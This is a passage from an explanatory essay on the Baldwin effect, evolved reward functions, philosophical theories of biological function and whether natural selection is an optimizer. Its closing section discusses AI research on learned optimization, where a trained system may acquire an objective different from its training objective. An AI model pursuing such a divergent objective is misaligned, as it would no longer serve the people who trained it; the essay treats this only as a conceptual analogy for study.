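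Without learning, the population would have to find by chance the one correct combination out of 2²⁰, or about a million. Even if every gene had an even chance of being right, a thousand organisms would have only about one chance in a thousand of including one with that combination. With learning, an organism that has any 0s still cannot find the full network, but about three of the first thousand have none. If one of these has ten ?s, it has a 62% chance of finding the network in its lifetime. Across all possible mixtures of genes, the chance that at least one organism in the first generation finds it is a little over 40%.

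Learning also lets selection favour an organism for having more of the right genes, whereas without learning it could favour only the complete set. Each time a 1 replaces a ?, the average number of trials needed halves, from 1,024 with ten ?s to 512 with nine and 256 with eight. After 50 generations, the 0s had gone and about 55% of the genes were 1s. Turney gives the average fitness by then as about 11.6, against about 1 without learning. The remaining ?s disappear slowly because they do little harm. An organism with five ?s needs only 32 trials on average and has a fitness of about 19.4.

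Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that these runs showed only that learning spreads, while Baldwin claimed that a learned trait becomes innate. They therefore ran the model until every organism had the same genes. With learning, the complete set of 1s took over in about 17% of runs. They estimated that without learning this would happen in about one run in ten million.

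The advantage of learning in this comparison depends heavily on the starting genes. A ? is no better than a 0 to an organism that can't learn, so the non-learners began with only a quarter of their genes right. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) started non-learners with half of their genes right, as expected if each gene were right or wrong at random. The complete set of right genes took over in 14 of 100 runs. Santos and colleagues calculated that an organism with the complete set would leave, on average, slightly more than one child like itself, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had thought that mating would break up the combination faster than it could spread. Learning does make partial solutions useful, as Hinton and Nowlan said, but the model gives no general figure for how much learning speeds up evolution.

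Cooperation, like learning, can make partial solutions useful. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) replaced learning with groups of four organisms, which succeed if each of the 20 right genes is present in at least one member. The average number of right genes per organism rose quickly from 6 to 16, then more slowly. If every small improvement already helps, selection can start without learning or cooperation, and Hinton and Nowlan accept that the Baldwin effect is of little interest in that case. They chose their example to be as hard as possible for unaided evolution. As of 2014, Santos and colleagues knew of no clear evidence for the Baldwin effect in nature.

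*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) studied a less artificial problem. The experiment began with 576 simulated bodies made of jointed limbs, which learned to move through trial and reward. The best body in a random group of four then produced a slightly altered copy, which inherited the body plan but had to learn to control it from scratch. Within ten generations, the learning time needed to reach a fixed standard of performance had halved, although selection depended only on performance at the end of learning. This seems to be partly because stable, energy-efficient bodies performed better in the end and were also easier to control from the start.

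Some bodies evolved on flat ground, while others evolved where they had to cross hills and rubble and push a box to a target. The second group did better on seven of eight new tasks, which fits the environmental complexity thesis. The experiment provides less evidence about where goals come from, because the researchers chose the rewards.

### Where rewards come from

Hinton and Nowlan mention in a footnote that their organisms must be able to recognise the right network when they find it, or they would keep resetting the switches. This ability has to exist before learning can help. Likewise, an animal that learns from reward needs some rewards it did not have to learn.

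In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which built-in rewards would serve an animal best. Their simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises only when it eats, and it cannot eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which assign a number to each combination of hunger and thirst, and let animals learn under each for 75,000 steps.

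Rewarding the animal only for eating, the obvious choice, did very poorly. The best rule also took thirst into account, giving a hungry animal −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Several rules beat the best rule that ignored thirst, and all of them penalised thirst. But if the penalty was too large, the animal drank too much and ate too little.

In a second experiment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the animals' lives. The best rule made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the animals spent their youth opening empty boxes, which looks a lot like play. They already had the skill when the food arrived.

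Singh and colleagues conclude from this that rewards can capture what stays the same from one life to the next, such as the fact that thirst prevents eating, while learning captures what differs, such as which corner has the water. But their computer tested every reward function on a list, so the results show which rewards work well, not that selection would find them. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, came closer to natural selection by simulating a population in which agents inherit their reward functions, and agents that keep up their energy live longer and have more children.

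### Planning with a model of the world

Trial and error is a poor way to learn when mistakes are dangerous. An animal with an internal model of what leads to what can reject a bad action without trying it. Dickinson's rats give some evidence of such a model, since they pressed the lever less once they disliked the food it used to bring. Okasha describes another possible case, scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. They delay hiding it if other birds are watching, and choose places the others can't see. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson argued in 2006 that only beliefs, desires and memories explain this behavior. They may be right, but the *Portia* spider's detours also looked like planning until someone found a simpler rule that explained them.

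If the jays do plan, they compare an expected result, such as a rival finding the food, with the alternatives. Selection acts on whether they actually eat the food and how that affects their breeding. A model that predicts an empty hiding place doesn't by itself make an animal prefer a full one, so a planner also needs a way to rank outcomes. That ranking comes from evolved rewards and from preferences that experience builds on them. Planning makes an animal much more flexible about how it reaches its goals, but those goals still depend on what its ancestors' bodies could register.

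### Why the goals are proxies

No animal could use fitness directly to guide its behavior, because most of the events that determine its fitness happen elsewhere or later, many of them after the animal is dead. Selection can shape responses only to things that past organisms could detect and act on, such as sweetness, warmth, or a mate's appearance. These become proxy goals because they correlated with fitness in the environment where the response evolved.

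In 1992, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. An animal uses the mechanisms that worked for its ancestors. It does not work out afresh how to leave the most descendants, whether or not its relatives' descendants are counted too.

The thirst experiment suggests another reason for proxies. Only eating raised fitness there, and the animals could detect it perfectly well, but those rewarded only for eating did worse than those also penalized for thirst. Events that directly raise fitness can be too rare for an animal to learn from in one lifetime, so a good proxy may be more useful than a perfect fitness sensor.

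A proxy promotes fitness only while the two are linked, and a change in the environment can break that link. In 1983, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with beer bottles left by the roadside. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps that reflected light much as a female's wing covers do. One male kept trying while ants were biting him. His behaviour was goal-directed by the standard of plasticity and persistence, but it could not produce offspring.

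The beetle could not notice the problem because his mechanism for finding mates responded to colour and texture, not to whether mating produced eggs. Selection could correct the response only over generations, and until then each new male would inherit the same preference.

Knowing about the mismatch does not remove the proxy either. People who know that saccharin provides no energy still find it sweet, and they have used their ability to plan to build factories that make it.

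## Two accounts of what a trait is for

A taste for sweetness leads people to eat fruit, and it also keeps saccharin factories in business. Most biologists would say the taste is for finding energy-rich food and the factories are a side effect. Explaining what makes this true is harder. In *The strangeness of functions*, the philosopher Justin Garson recounts that when he asks biologists what a function is, they often reply that it is just what a trait does. By that definition, one function of zebra stripes would be to entertain tourists on safari, which nobody believes.

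In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula. The function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Zebras probably have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, and certainly not because tourists like them. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with redirecting the debate. But Wright's formula fits too many things. In 1976, Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices gas leaking from a hose and passes out before he can mend it. The leak continues because it knocked him out, and he is unconscious because of the leak. Wright's formula therefore implies that the leak has the function of knocking out the scientist.

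### Selected effects and causal roles

In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by making Wright's "because" refer to selection. For Neander, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that helped their owners or their owners' relatives reproduce, which led selection to favour the genes behind the part. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), refers more broadly to copying, so her definition can also cover things without genes, such as phrases in a language.

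Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (2022), combine the main versions into one definition. A trait in a population has the effect F as its function if and only if:

- some ancestral populations contained both the trait and alternatives to it;
- ancestors with the trait were more likely to produce F than those with an alternative;
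- producing F made some of them leave more offspring than they would have left with an alternative; and
- the trait's present frequency is partly due to selection for it on that account.

This is the selected-effects theory. It treats a function as part of the answer to why a trait is there.

Robert Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), thought that functions answer a different question. Philosophers before him had assumed that they explain the presence of a part, and he complained that nobody had properly defended this. Ernest Nagel, for example, took "the heart has the function of pumping blood" to mean that animals with a circulation pump blood only if they have a heart, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* explains. For Cummins, a function explains how a system manages to do something. Take a system that can do G, and an analysis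 of how it does so. Relative to that analysis, a part has the function of doing F if and only if:

- the part can do F in that system; and
- the analysis adequately explains the system's ability to do G, partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

On the causal-role theory, the heart's function is to pump because its ability to pump helps explain how the body delivers oxygen to its tissues. Pistons have a function in a car for the same kind of reason. How a part came to be there does not affect its function.

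### Hearts, noses and a man from a swamp

Both theories imply that hearts are for pumping, but they differ on the sound hearts make. Selection did not favour hearts for their thumping, so the thump is not a selected effect. Whether it has a causal role depends on what one is analysing. It helps explain how a doctor with a stethoscope can detect a faulty valve, but not how blood circulates. Cummins thought an analysis was worth giving only if the system does something much more complicated than its parts do. This excludes many trivial functions but still allows unwelcome ones. For example, one can give a perfectly good analysis of how a tumour that makes blood vessels grow towards it contributes to the patient's death.

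Some babies are born with a hole in the wall between two chambers of the heart. On the selected-effects theory, such a heart still has the function of pumping blood, because that is what ancestral hearts did, and if it pumps badly it is malfunctioning. Under Cummins's definition, a heart that cannot keep blood circulating lacks that function. Cummins accepted this, and some philosophers argue that biologists can do without the idea of malfunction, though doctors seem to need it.

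Paul Davies objected in 2001 that the selected-effects theory can't account for malfunction either. If an organ must do what hearts were selected to do to count as a heart, an organ that can't pump isn't a heart, so it can't be a defective heart. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers that we can identify hearts partly by their structure. We could also identify them by ancestry, since a misshapen heart is descended from working ones.

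Noses hold up glasses, but they evolved long before glasses existed, so holding up glasses cannot be a selected effect. It can still be a causal role when we explain how a pair of glasses corrects someone's sight.

William Harvey's work is a harder case for the selected-effects account. He identified the heart's function as pumping blood in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. If "function" means an effect that selection favoured, it seems Harvey could not have understood his own claim. Millikan replies that her theory describes what functions are, whatever people have in mind when they use the word. People could likewise identify water before anyone knew it was H₂O. Neander defends the theory as an analysis of what present-day biologists mean, which need not be what Harvey meant. Either reply answers the objection, but Harvey's success still supports Cummins's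 account. Harvey worked out what the heart contributes to the circulation, and biologists usually have to do something similar before they can ask what selection favoured.

In a 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, the tree's molecules form an exact copy of Davidson, who is standing nearby. The copy, Swampman, walks home and talks as Davidson would. Swampman's heart has a causal role in keeping him alive, but it has no ancestors, so it has no selected effect and, on that account, cannot malfunction even if it stops. Supporters of the selected-effects account generally accept this, arguing that a theory of the functions real organisms have need not fit an impossible organism.

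That is a reasonable answer to Swampman, but less extreme cases do occur. The first bacterium with a mutation that makes it resistant to streptomycin survives the drug because of that mutation. On the selected-effects theory, the mutation has no function in that bacterium because selection has not yet favoured it, although the copies in the bacterium's descendants will have one.

### Traits that change their use

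Feathers may first have spread because they attracted mates, then helped animals keep warm, and only later helped them fly. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" in 1982 for a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, and was then co-opted for a new one. An older term, "pre-adaptation", wrongly implied that the trait had evolved in preparation for its later use.

If a function is whatever first made a trait spread, a pigeon's wing feathers may still be for display. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed in 1994 that functions depend on recent selection. On this view, flight is now a function of the wing feathers because birds whose feathers were better for flying have recently left more young. Down feathers, which keep birds warm, can have a different function. Paul Griffiths made a similar proposal in 1993.

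This "modern history" theory also explains how a trait can lose a function. The human appendix, for example, need not still have the function it had in distant ancestors that ate more leaves. The theory is less clear about how recent selection must be to count. It also has trouble with traits that have stopped varying. If no variant without a heart has lived long enough to compete in the last million years, one has to either count the early deaths of defective embryos as selection or say that hearts have no recent selected effect.

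Other functions arise within one lifetime. Garson gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father and then cries that way more often. Connections between neurons can also survive because of what they do, while others disappear. Neither the habit nor the connection has offspring, so Garson defines a function as an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population. On this definition, functions can conflict. The brain's reward system may have evolved to make people pursue food and sex, but it may also acquire the function of making an addict pursue cocaine instead.

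Bourrat (2021) objects that the extension gives functions to things that do not seem to have them, since hard pebbles on a beach also outlast soft ones. Garson tried to exclude pebbles by requiring the members of a population to affect one another's chances of lasting. His critics replied that stones in a rock tumbler meet this requirement. Garson points out that requiring reproduction would not remove all the odd cases either. Clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection as they grow and split, but a crystal that fails to split is not malfunctioning.

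The extension may be unnecessary. Millikan had already argued that a mechanism can pass on a function to what it makes. A chameleon on an unfamiliar background may produce a pattern of colours that no chameleon has ever had, but the pattern is for camouflage because the mechanism that produced it is. Roloff defends this approach in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. It works well for the chameleon and perhaps for the infant, whose capacity to learn evolved, but less well for the addict, because the reward system never had the function of producing a craving for cocaine.

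### Hawks, doves and finches

Supporters of selected effects often argue that only their theory lets a function explain why a trait exists. Christie and colleagues reply that this is true only when selection is simple. Suppose flies always avoid stripes. Striped zebras then replace plain ones, and "stripes deter flies" is a good summary of why. But suppose flies evolve to prefer whichever pattern is more common. Stripes then deter flies while they are rare, but would attract flies if most animals had them. The function of stripes is to deter flies in both cases, but in the second, citing that function leaves out the most important fact, that rare patterns have the advantage.

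Christie and colleagues' main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds are aggressive and take nest holes from black-headed ones, which spend more effort on their young. Both kinds persist, with about three black-headed birds to every red-headed one.

Biologists model such cases with a game in which "hawks" fight over a resource worth *V* and "doves" give way. A hawk takes everything from a dove, and two doves share. Two hawks fight at a cost *C*, and each ends up on average with (*V* − *C*)/2. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, the average gains are

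hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

These are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. So if the harm from a fight is four times the value of the resource, a quarter of the population will be hawks. With *V* = 1 and *C* = 4, hawks average 0.75 and doves 0.45 when one animal in ten is a hawk, so hawks spread. When half are hawks, they average −0.25 and doves 0.25, so hawks decline.

The red-headed finches' high testosterone functions to defeat rivals for nest holes. Christie and colleagues object that this does not explain why a quarter of the birds have high testosterone instead of all or none. It may not explain why any birds have it, because in some models a population of only red-headed birds would collapse. They add that if black-headed birds had invaded an all-red population, red-headed birds would only have declined before reaching the present balance, so their aggression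 would have no selected effect.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, thinks that most of this is harmless. A trait's function never fully explains the trait. Even in simple cases, one also needs to know what the alternatives were and how the trait is inherited. The history must determine the function, but nobody needs to be able to infer the history from the function. In the invaded population, selection can maintain a trait without ever having spread it. Red-headed birds would soon disappear if they stopped winning nest holes.

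Garson agrees that recent selection is only part of the explanation. He also argues that a trait's function need only help explain why the trait is present in a population at all. About 1% of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females, and their unusual features still have functions.

Okasha finds a different case more troubling. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males defeat blue ones and take large territories, yellow males sneak matings from orange ones, and blue males keep yellow ones out. So each type becomes common, creates an opportunity for the type that beats it, and declines. The selected-effects theory gives every type's strategy a function, based on the times when it was spreading. But at any given time, most of the lizards use a strategy that selection disfavors, and Okasha doubts that it then makes sense to ask what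 the strategy is for. If a function also required a current benefit, each strategy would repeatedly lose and regain its function during the cycle.

Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, accepts that functions were never meant to be full explanations, but asks why we should single out the helpful effects. If stripes deter flies half the time and attract them the other half, the two effects matter equally to how common stripes are. Kingsbury replies that the selected-effects theory concerns only what a trait did on the occasions when it improved fitness. This is true, but it restates the choice without justifying it. The better justification is that people who ask what a trait is for are asking about its benefits. So explaining how common a trait is and saying what it is for are separate tasks, and the selected-effects theory is better suited to the second.

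### How much of the genome is functional?

In 2012, the ENCODE project, a large international effort to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, announced that about 80% of the genome was functional. This astonished many evolutionary biologists, who thought most of it was "junk" that does little or nothing for the organism. They thought so partly because an onion has about five times as much DNA as a person, and partly because comparisons with other mammals showed that selection seemed to have preserved only around a tenth of the human genome.

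ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it showed reproducible biochemical activity, for instance if a protein attached to it or the cell copied it into RNA. Garson recounts in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* that critics accused the project of confusing causal roles with selected effects, and cited philosophers of biology in support. But ENCODE's standard was looser than Cummins's, because a cell may copy some DNA into RNA and then destroy the RNA, in which case the copying need not help to explain anything else the cell does.

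The choice of definition has practical consequences. A geneticist who finds a mutation in a patient wants to know whether it could have caused the illness. If selection has kept that stretch of DNA the same for millions of years, a change there is more likely to be harmful. The fact that a protein sometimes attaches to that DNA is much weaker evidence that the change is harmful.

The dispute is a good argument for keeping two notions of function and saying which one is in use. Palaeontologists often cannot discover what selection favoured in an extinct animal, but they can work out from its bones what a joint allowed it to do. In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson rejects the idea that each field should have its own notion, because researchers within a single field use both. Geneticists were on both sides of the ENCODE dispute, which supports his view.

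### Functions without selection

Some philosophers want a single theory that explains malfunction and the presence of a trait without referring to selection. Organizational theories start from the way living things maintain themselves. In the version by Matteo Mossio and colleagues (2009), which Chen quotes, a type of trait has a function in a system if and only if:

- the trait helps to maintain the system's organization;
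- that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait; and
- the system has differentiated parts.

On the organizational account, a trait has a function if it is one of several parts that help maintain an organism in different ways, and the organism maintains it in turn. A heart meets this condition because it pumps blood to the whole body, including its own muscle. A candle flame keeps itself alight by melting wax, but it does not have parts that contribute in different ways. Because the account does not depend on evolutionary history, it implies that the heart of Swampman, an imagined exact copy of a man formed by chance, has a function from the moment he appears.

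Organizational theories have more trouble with traits that benefit another organism. Milk maintains the young, and producing it takes energy from the mother. These theories can give milk a function if the self-maintaining system extends over generations. But Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that milk would then have its function because of what it did in earlier generations, which is very close to Wright's formula.

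Forward-looking theories define a trait's function by what the trait tends to do for survival or reproduction from now on. Bigelow and Pargetter defend one such theory in *Functions* (1987). It gives the new streptomycin mutation a function at once, which seems right. But a future benefit cannot explain why a trait is already there, and a ruined heart no longer tends to do anything useful, so on this view it has no function. Boorse deals with the ruined heart by comparing it with what is typical of the species. But if a disease damaged nearly everybody's heart, damaged hearts would be typical, unless the comparison included people who lived before the disease.

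Garson argues that all the leading alternatives to the selected-effects account rely on this kind of history somewhere. Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson misinterprets them. Even if Garson is right, the history they need may be only a record of what was normal, which is much less than a history of selection.

### Why a function is not always a goal

In 1973, Wright used freshwater plankton that rise and sink with the light to show that a behaviour's function can differ from its goal. He took the goal to be fairly constant light and the function to be a steady supply of oxygen, the level of which varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks the behaviour more likely helped the plankton escape predators, but agrees that its goal and function can differ.

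Wright also thought that a function could differ from a goal by being a later result of it. Okasha is less sure. A swallow flies south, reaches a warm place and finds insects there. If finding insects helped its ancestors to breed, so did reaching the warm place, and one could call either the function. The plankton may be similar. Dim water hides them from fish that hunt by sight, so one could also call reaching dim water the function.

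Even so, claims about goals and claims about functions need different evidence. A researcher can find out what the plankton are steering by if they change only the light, but to learn what the habit is for, they have to ask which plankton survived in the past, and why. An organism can also reach its goal without the trait serving its function. If the dim water held predators that hunt by touch instead of sight, plankton that followed the light would still reach their goal, but the habit would no longer protect them.

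## Is natural selection an optimizer?

It is tempting to say that natural selection optimized plankton for hiding from fish. This could just mean that the habit works well, or it could be a claim about the process that produced it. People who call a process an optimizer mean at least four different things:

- it always raises some quantity, such as the average fitness of a population;
- it searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it;
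- it ends in one small region of possible states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way;
- it tries out many candidates and keeps the better ones, instead of steering a single course.

A process can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A thermostat, for example, brings a room to 20 degrees from many starting temperatures but does not search for anything. With natural selection, biologists have argued longest about average fitness.

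### When average fitness rises

Fitness here has to mean expected number of offspring, measured on a fixed scale. If we divided each organism's fitness by the population's average, the average of the results would always be 1 and could not rise.

In one simple case, selection never lowers the average. Take a large asexual population in which type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* and has a constant fitness *wᵢ*. The mean fitness is *w̄* = Σ *pᵢwᵢ*. A generation later, the type's share is *pᵢwᵢ*/*w̄*, so the new mean is Σ *pᵢwᵢ*²/*w̄*, and the change is

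*w̄*′ − *w̄* = (Σ *pᵢwᵢ*² − *w̄*²)/*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄*.

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. If two types are equally common and have fitness 1 and 2, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The mean therefore rises by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, to 1.67. In the next two generations it reaches 1.8 and then 1.89. The rise slows because the fitter type is replacing the other, which reduces the variance. Without new mutations, the mean cannot exceed 2.

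Mean fitness is less predictable in sexual populations. Birch (2015) writes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that it reliably rises in models where fitness differences come from a single gene, mating is random, fitness does not depend on how common each type is, and organisms differ only in their chances of survival. If any of these assumptions fails, mean fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise.

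Even if selection always increases a population's mean fitness, the population may not reach the highest mean fitness possible. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape in which height represents mean fitness. A population on a low hill would have to go down before it could climb a higher one, so selection could leave it on the low hill.

### How selection can lower the average

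Fitness often depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Suppose that organisms meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, the average numbers of offspring are

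cooperator: 3*p*

defector: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

Defectors do better whatever the value of *p*, so they spread. The population mean is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls as *p* falls.

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 12 | 3% | 1.09 |

Within about a dozen generations, selection takes the population from nearly the highest possible average to nearly the lowest, without any mutation, accident or environmental change. In 1999, Paul Turner and Lin Chao reported a real case in a virus that infects bacteria. When several viruses shared a cell, selfish variants benefited from proteins that the others had made, and they spread even though they lowered the population's fitness.

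### Fisher's theorem

In 1930, Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, published a theorem that seemed to rule out any fall in average fitness. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" is that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Average fitness could indeed never fall if the theorem applied to the whole change in it.

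Other geneticists could not follow Fisher's derivation, and many concluded that the theorem held only under special conditions. *Fisher’s ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear* (Price, 1972) showed that the theorem is always true if it is read as describing only part of the change in mean fitness. That part is the change that results when selection alters gene frequencies while each gene's average effect is held at its old value. A gene's average effect is roughly how much an organism's fitness would change if it had one more copy of the gene.

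Ewens and Lessard (2015), in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, credit Price with making the theorem understandable. For populations with separate generations, they give this partial change as the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. "Additive" variance is the part that can be predicted by adding up the average effects of each organism's genes. The two formulas match because all the variance in the asexual example is additive.

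Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the whole change as

Δ*w̄* = Σ *bᵢ*Δ*pᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ*′Δ*bᵢ*,

where *bᵢ* is a gene's average effect, *pᵢ* its frequency, and *pᵢ*′ its frequency in the next generation. Fisher's theorem gives the value of the first sum. The second sum covers everything that alters what a gene does for fitness, including the climate, other species, crowding and the other genes in the population.

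In the prisoner's dilemma, Fisher's part of the change in mean fitness can be positive while the total change is negative. When half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3. The mean is 2.25 and the variance 0.5625, so Fisher's part is 0.5625/2.25, or +0.25. Selection reduces the cooperators to a third of the population. If each type still had as many offspring as before, the mean would rise to 2.5. But everyone now meets fewer cooperators, which lowers the mean by 0.61, to 1.89. The total change is therefore −0.36.

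Price concluded that mean fitness is about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise. Selection adapts organisms to the conditions of a moment ago, and conditions keep changing. Fisher had not claimed otherwise. He knew that mean fitness must stay close to the level at which a population just replaces itself. Otherwise the species would die out or overrun the earth.

Biologists disagree about whether the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher's theorem describes is the part that selection causes. *The purpose of adaptation*, by Gardner (2017), treats the theorem as the formal basis for the view that organisms look as if their purpose were to maximize fitness. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* defends the similar view that selection always improves fitness, although other forces may outweigh it. Birch objects that when selection changes how common genes are, it often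 changes their average effects too, so selection can also cause losses in fitness that Fisher's approach attributes to the environment. This seems right for the prisoner's dilemma, because selection alone made cooperators scarce.

Okasha suggests reading Fisher's theorem as a claim about selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the other genes. Birch replies that this makes the claim empty in the cases that matter, because selection in those cases always changes the environment. Frank is more sympathetic to Fisher and compares the partial change to the force of gravity, which physicists study separately from friction. He doesn't expect the dispute to be resolved and advises people to understand both views.

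The comparison with gravity is reasonable, but we cannot predict where an object will end up from one force alone. Alan Grafen defends the theorem, but acknowledges in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020) that most mathematical population geneticists think nobody has yet found any biological significance in it. So the theorem is poor evidence that selection optimizes average fitness.

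### Genes that work in combination

Sex can lower average fitness by breaking up good combinations of genes. Suppose each organism has one copy of each of two genes, which come in versions A or a and B or b. Organisms with AB or ab have a fitness of 1, and those with Ab or aB have a fitness of 0.5. At first, half the population is AB and half is ab, so the mean fitness is 1. If they mate at random and the genes are inherited independently, half the matings are between unlike parents, and half the offspring of those matings are Ab or aB. A quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 0.5, and the mean drops to 0.875, then to 0.84 a generation later.

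The frequencies of A and B remain at one half throughout, so they do not determine mean fitness. Deakin (1973) reports in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* that the statistician P. A. P. Moran proved this result in 1964. Moran also proved that mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next, and that the points where a population comes to rest are not, in general, peaks of mean fitness. Wright's landscape is misleading for such genes because a population with given gene frequencies has no single height on it.

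One could attribute the fall in this example to sex rather than selection. The population would also recover once one good combination became more common than the other by chance, because selection would then favour both of its genes. Moran's own model is harder to dismiss because its population settles far from any peak.

Sex can also help selection. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) proves that if each gene adds its own contribution to fitness, a very large sexual population raises its mean fitness more efficiently than an asexual one. The difficulty arises when a gene's value depends on which other genes accompany it.

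One copy of the sickle version of a gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell disease, a serious illness. Suppose that fitness is 1 for people with one copy, 1 − *s* for people with none, and 1 − *t* for people with two. Selection stops changing how common the sickle version is when it makes up *s*/(*s* + *t*) of all copies of the gene. If *s* is 0.1 and *t* is 0.9, that share is one tenth. With random mating, 81% of newborns then have no sickle copy, 18% have one and 1% have two, and the mean fitness is 0.91.

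This is the highest mean that a randomly mating population can have with these figures. Without the sickle version the mean would be 0.90, so selection has not lowered the average here. But most newborns lack the best combination, and selection cannot give it to everyone, because on average only half the children of two carriers are carriers. If people reproduced asexually, carriers would pass on their combination intact and the mean could reach 1. The case therefore counts against the idea that selection fills a population with the fittest organisms available.

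### Heading for a target

Some writers on AI define an optimizing system as one that moves from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so if something disturbs it. Mathematicians call such a set an attractor. The definition resembles Nagel's tests for goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence, but lacks his extra condition to exclude the marble in the bowl. The marble therefore counts as a weak optimizing system, and a team of builders as a stronger one because they can recover from more kinds of interference.

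Populations under selection often meet this definition. If somebody adds cooperators to the prisoner's dilemma population, selection removes them again. The frequency of the sickle version returns to one tenth after a disturbance. But the target need not be good for anyone. Selection leads to universal defection even though that is the worst outcome for the average organism.

Selection may also have no target. In the simple account of their rivalry, populations of side-blotched lizards keep cycling between orange, yellow and blue throats. Over long periods the environment also changes, so a population that was heading for one state begins to head for another. Selection therefore has many temporary targets, and the one a population approaches often depends on its history. For example, desert plants with different histories survive drought in different ways.

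Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of how small a target a process hits. One ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the actual outcome, and calculates

bits = log₂(1/share).

Each extra bit of optimization means a target half the size. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation of learning, only one arrangement of connections out of 2²⁰ was useful, so finding it scores 20 bits. In the prisoner's dilemma, if we rank outcomes by average offspring, everyone defecting scores 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good.

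The score depends on the ranking, and every outcome is at the top of some ranking. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses would score 30 bits for someone who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore thinks we should treat something as an optimizer only if this helps us predict what it will do. Selection can pass this test. A biologist who adds streptomycin to a large culture of bacteria can predict that the survivors' descendants will be resistant, without knowing which cell will carry the mutation. But the ranking used in that prediction holds only while the drug is present.

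A reader objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. About a million random guesses have a better than even chance of hitting a one-in-a-million target, and a hit would score the same 20 bits as one from a single well-aimed attempt. The measure therefore shows how unlikely a result is by chance, but not how efficiently the process found it.

### Searching and steering

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer more narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A program that compares plans before choosing one is an optimizer, and so is the algorithm that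 adjusts an AI model's weights during training.

Natural selection does not meet this definition, at least if we take "represented" literally. The code that trains a model contains a formula for scoring it, and a programmer could replace that formula to train for something else. A population contains no such formula. Births and deaths determine fitness, and nothing compares them with a standard. Artificial selection is different, because a pigeon fancier has an objective in mind.

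Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution "to a first approximation" as an optimizer whose objective is genetic fitness. They use this analogy to explain how one optimizer could produce another with a different objective, as when evolution produced human brains and some people then chose not to have children. They add that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny. It can still illustrate their point, because people can plan for things other than reproduction whether or not natural selection has an objective.

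In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) thinks the definition leaves out too much, including plants and perhaps guided missiles. He distinguishes "selection", in which a process can try many options and compare the results, from "control", in which a system has only one course and must correct it along the way. A program that tests thousands of bridge designs is selecting, while a heat-seeking missile is controlling. A chess program does both, since it compares many possible moves but can play the actual game only once.

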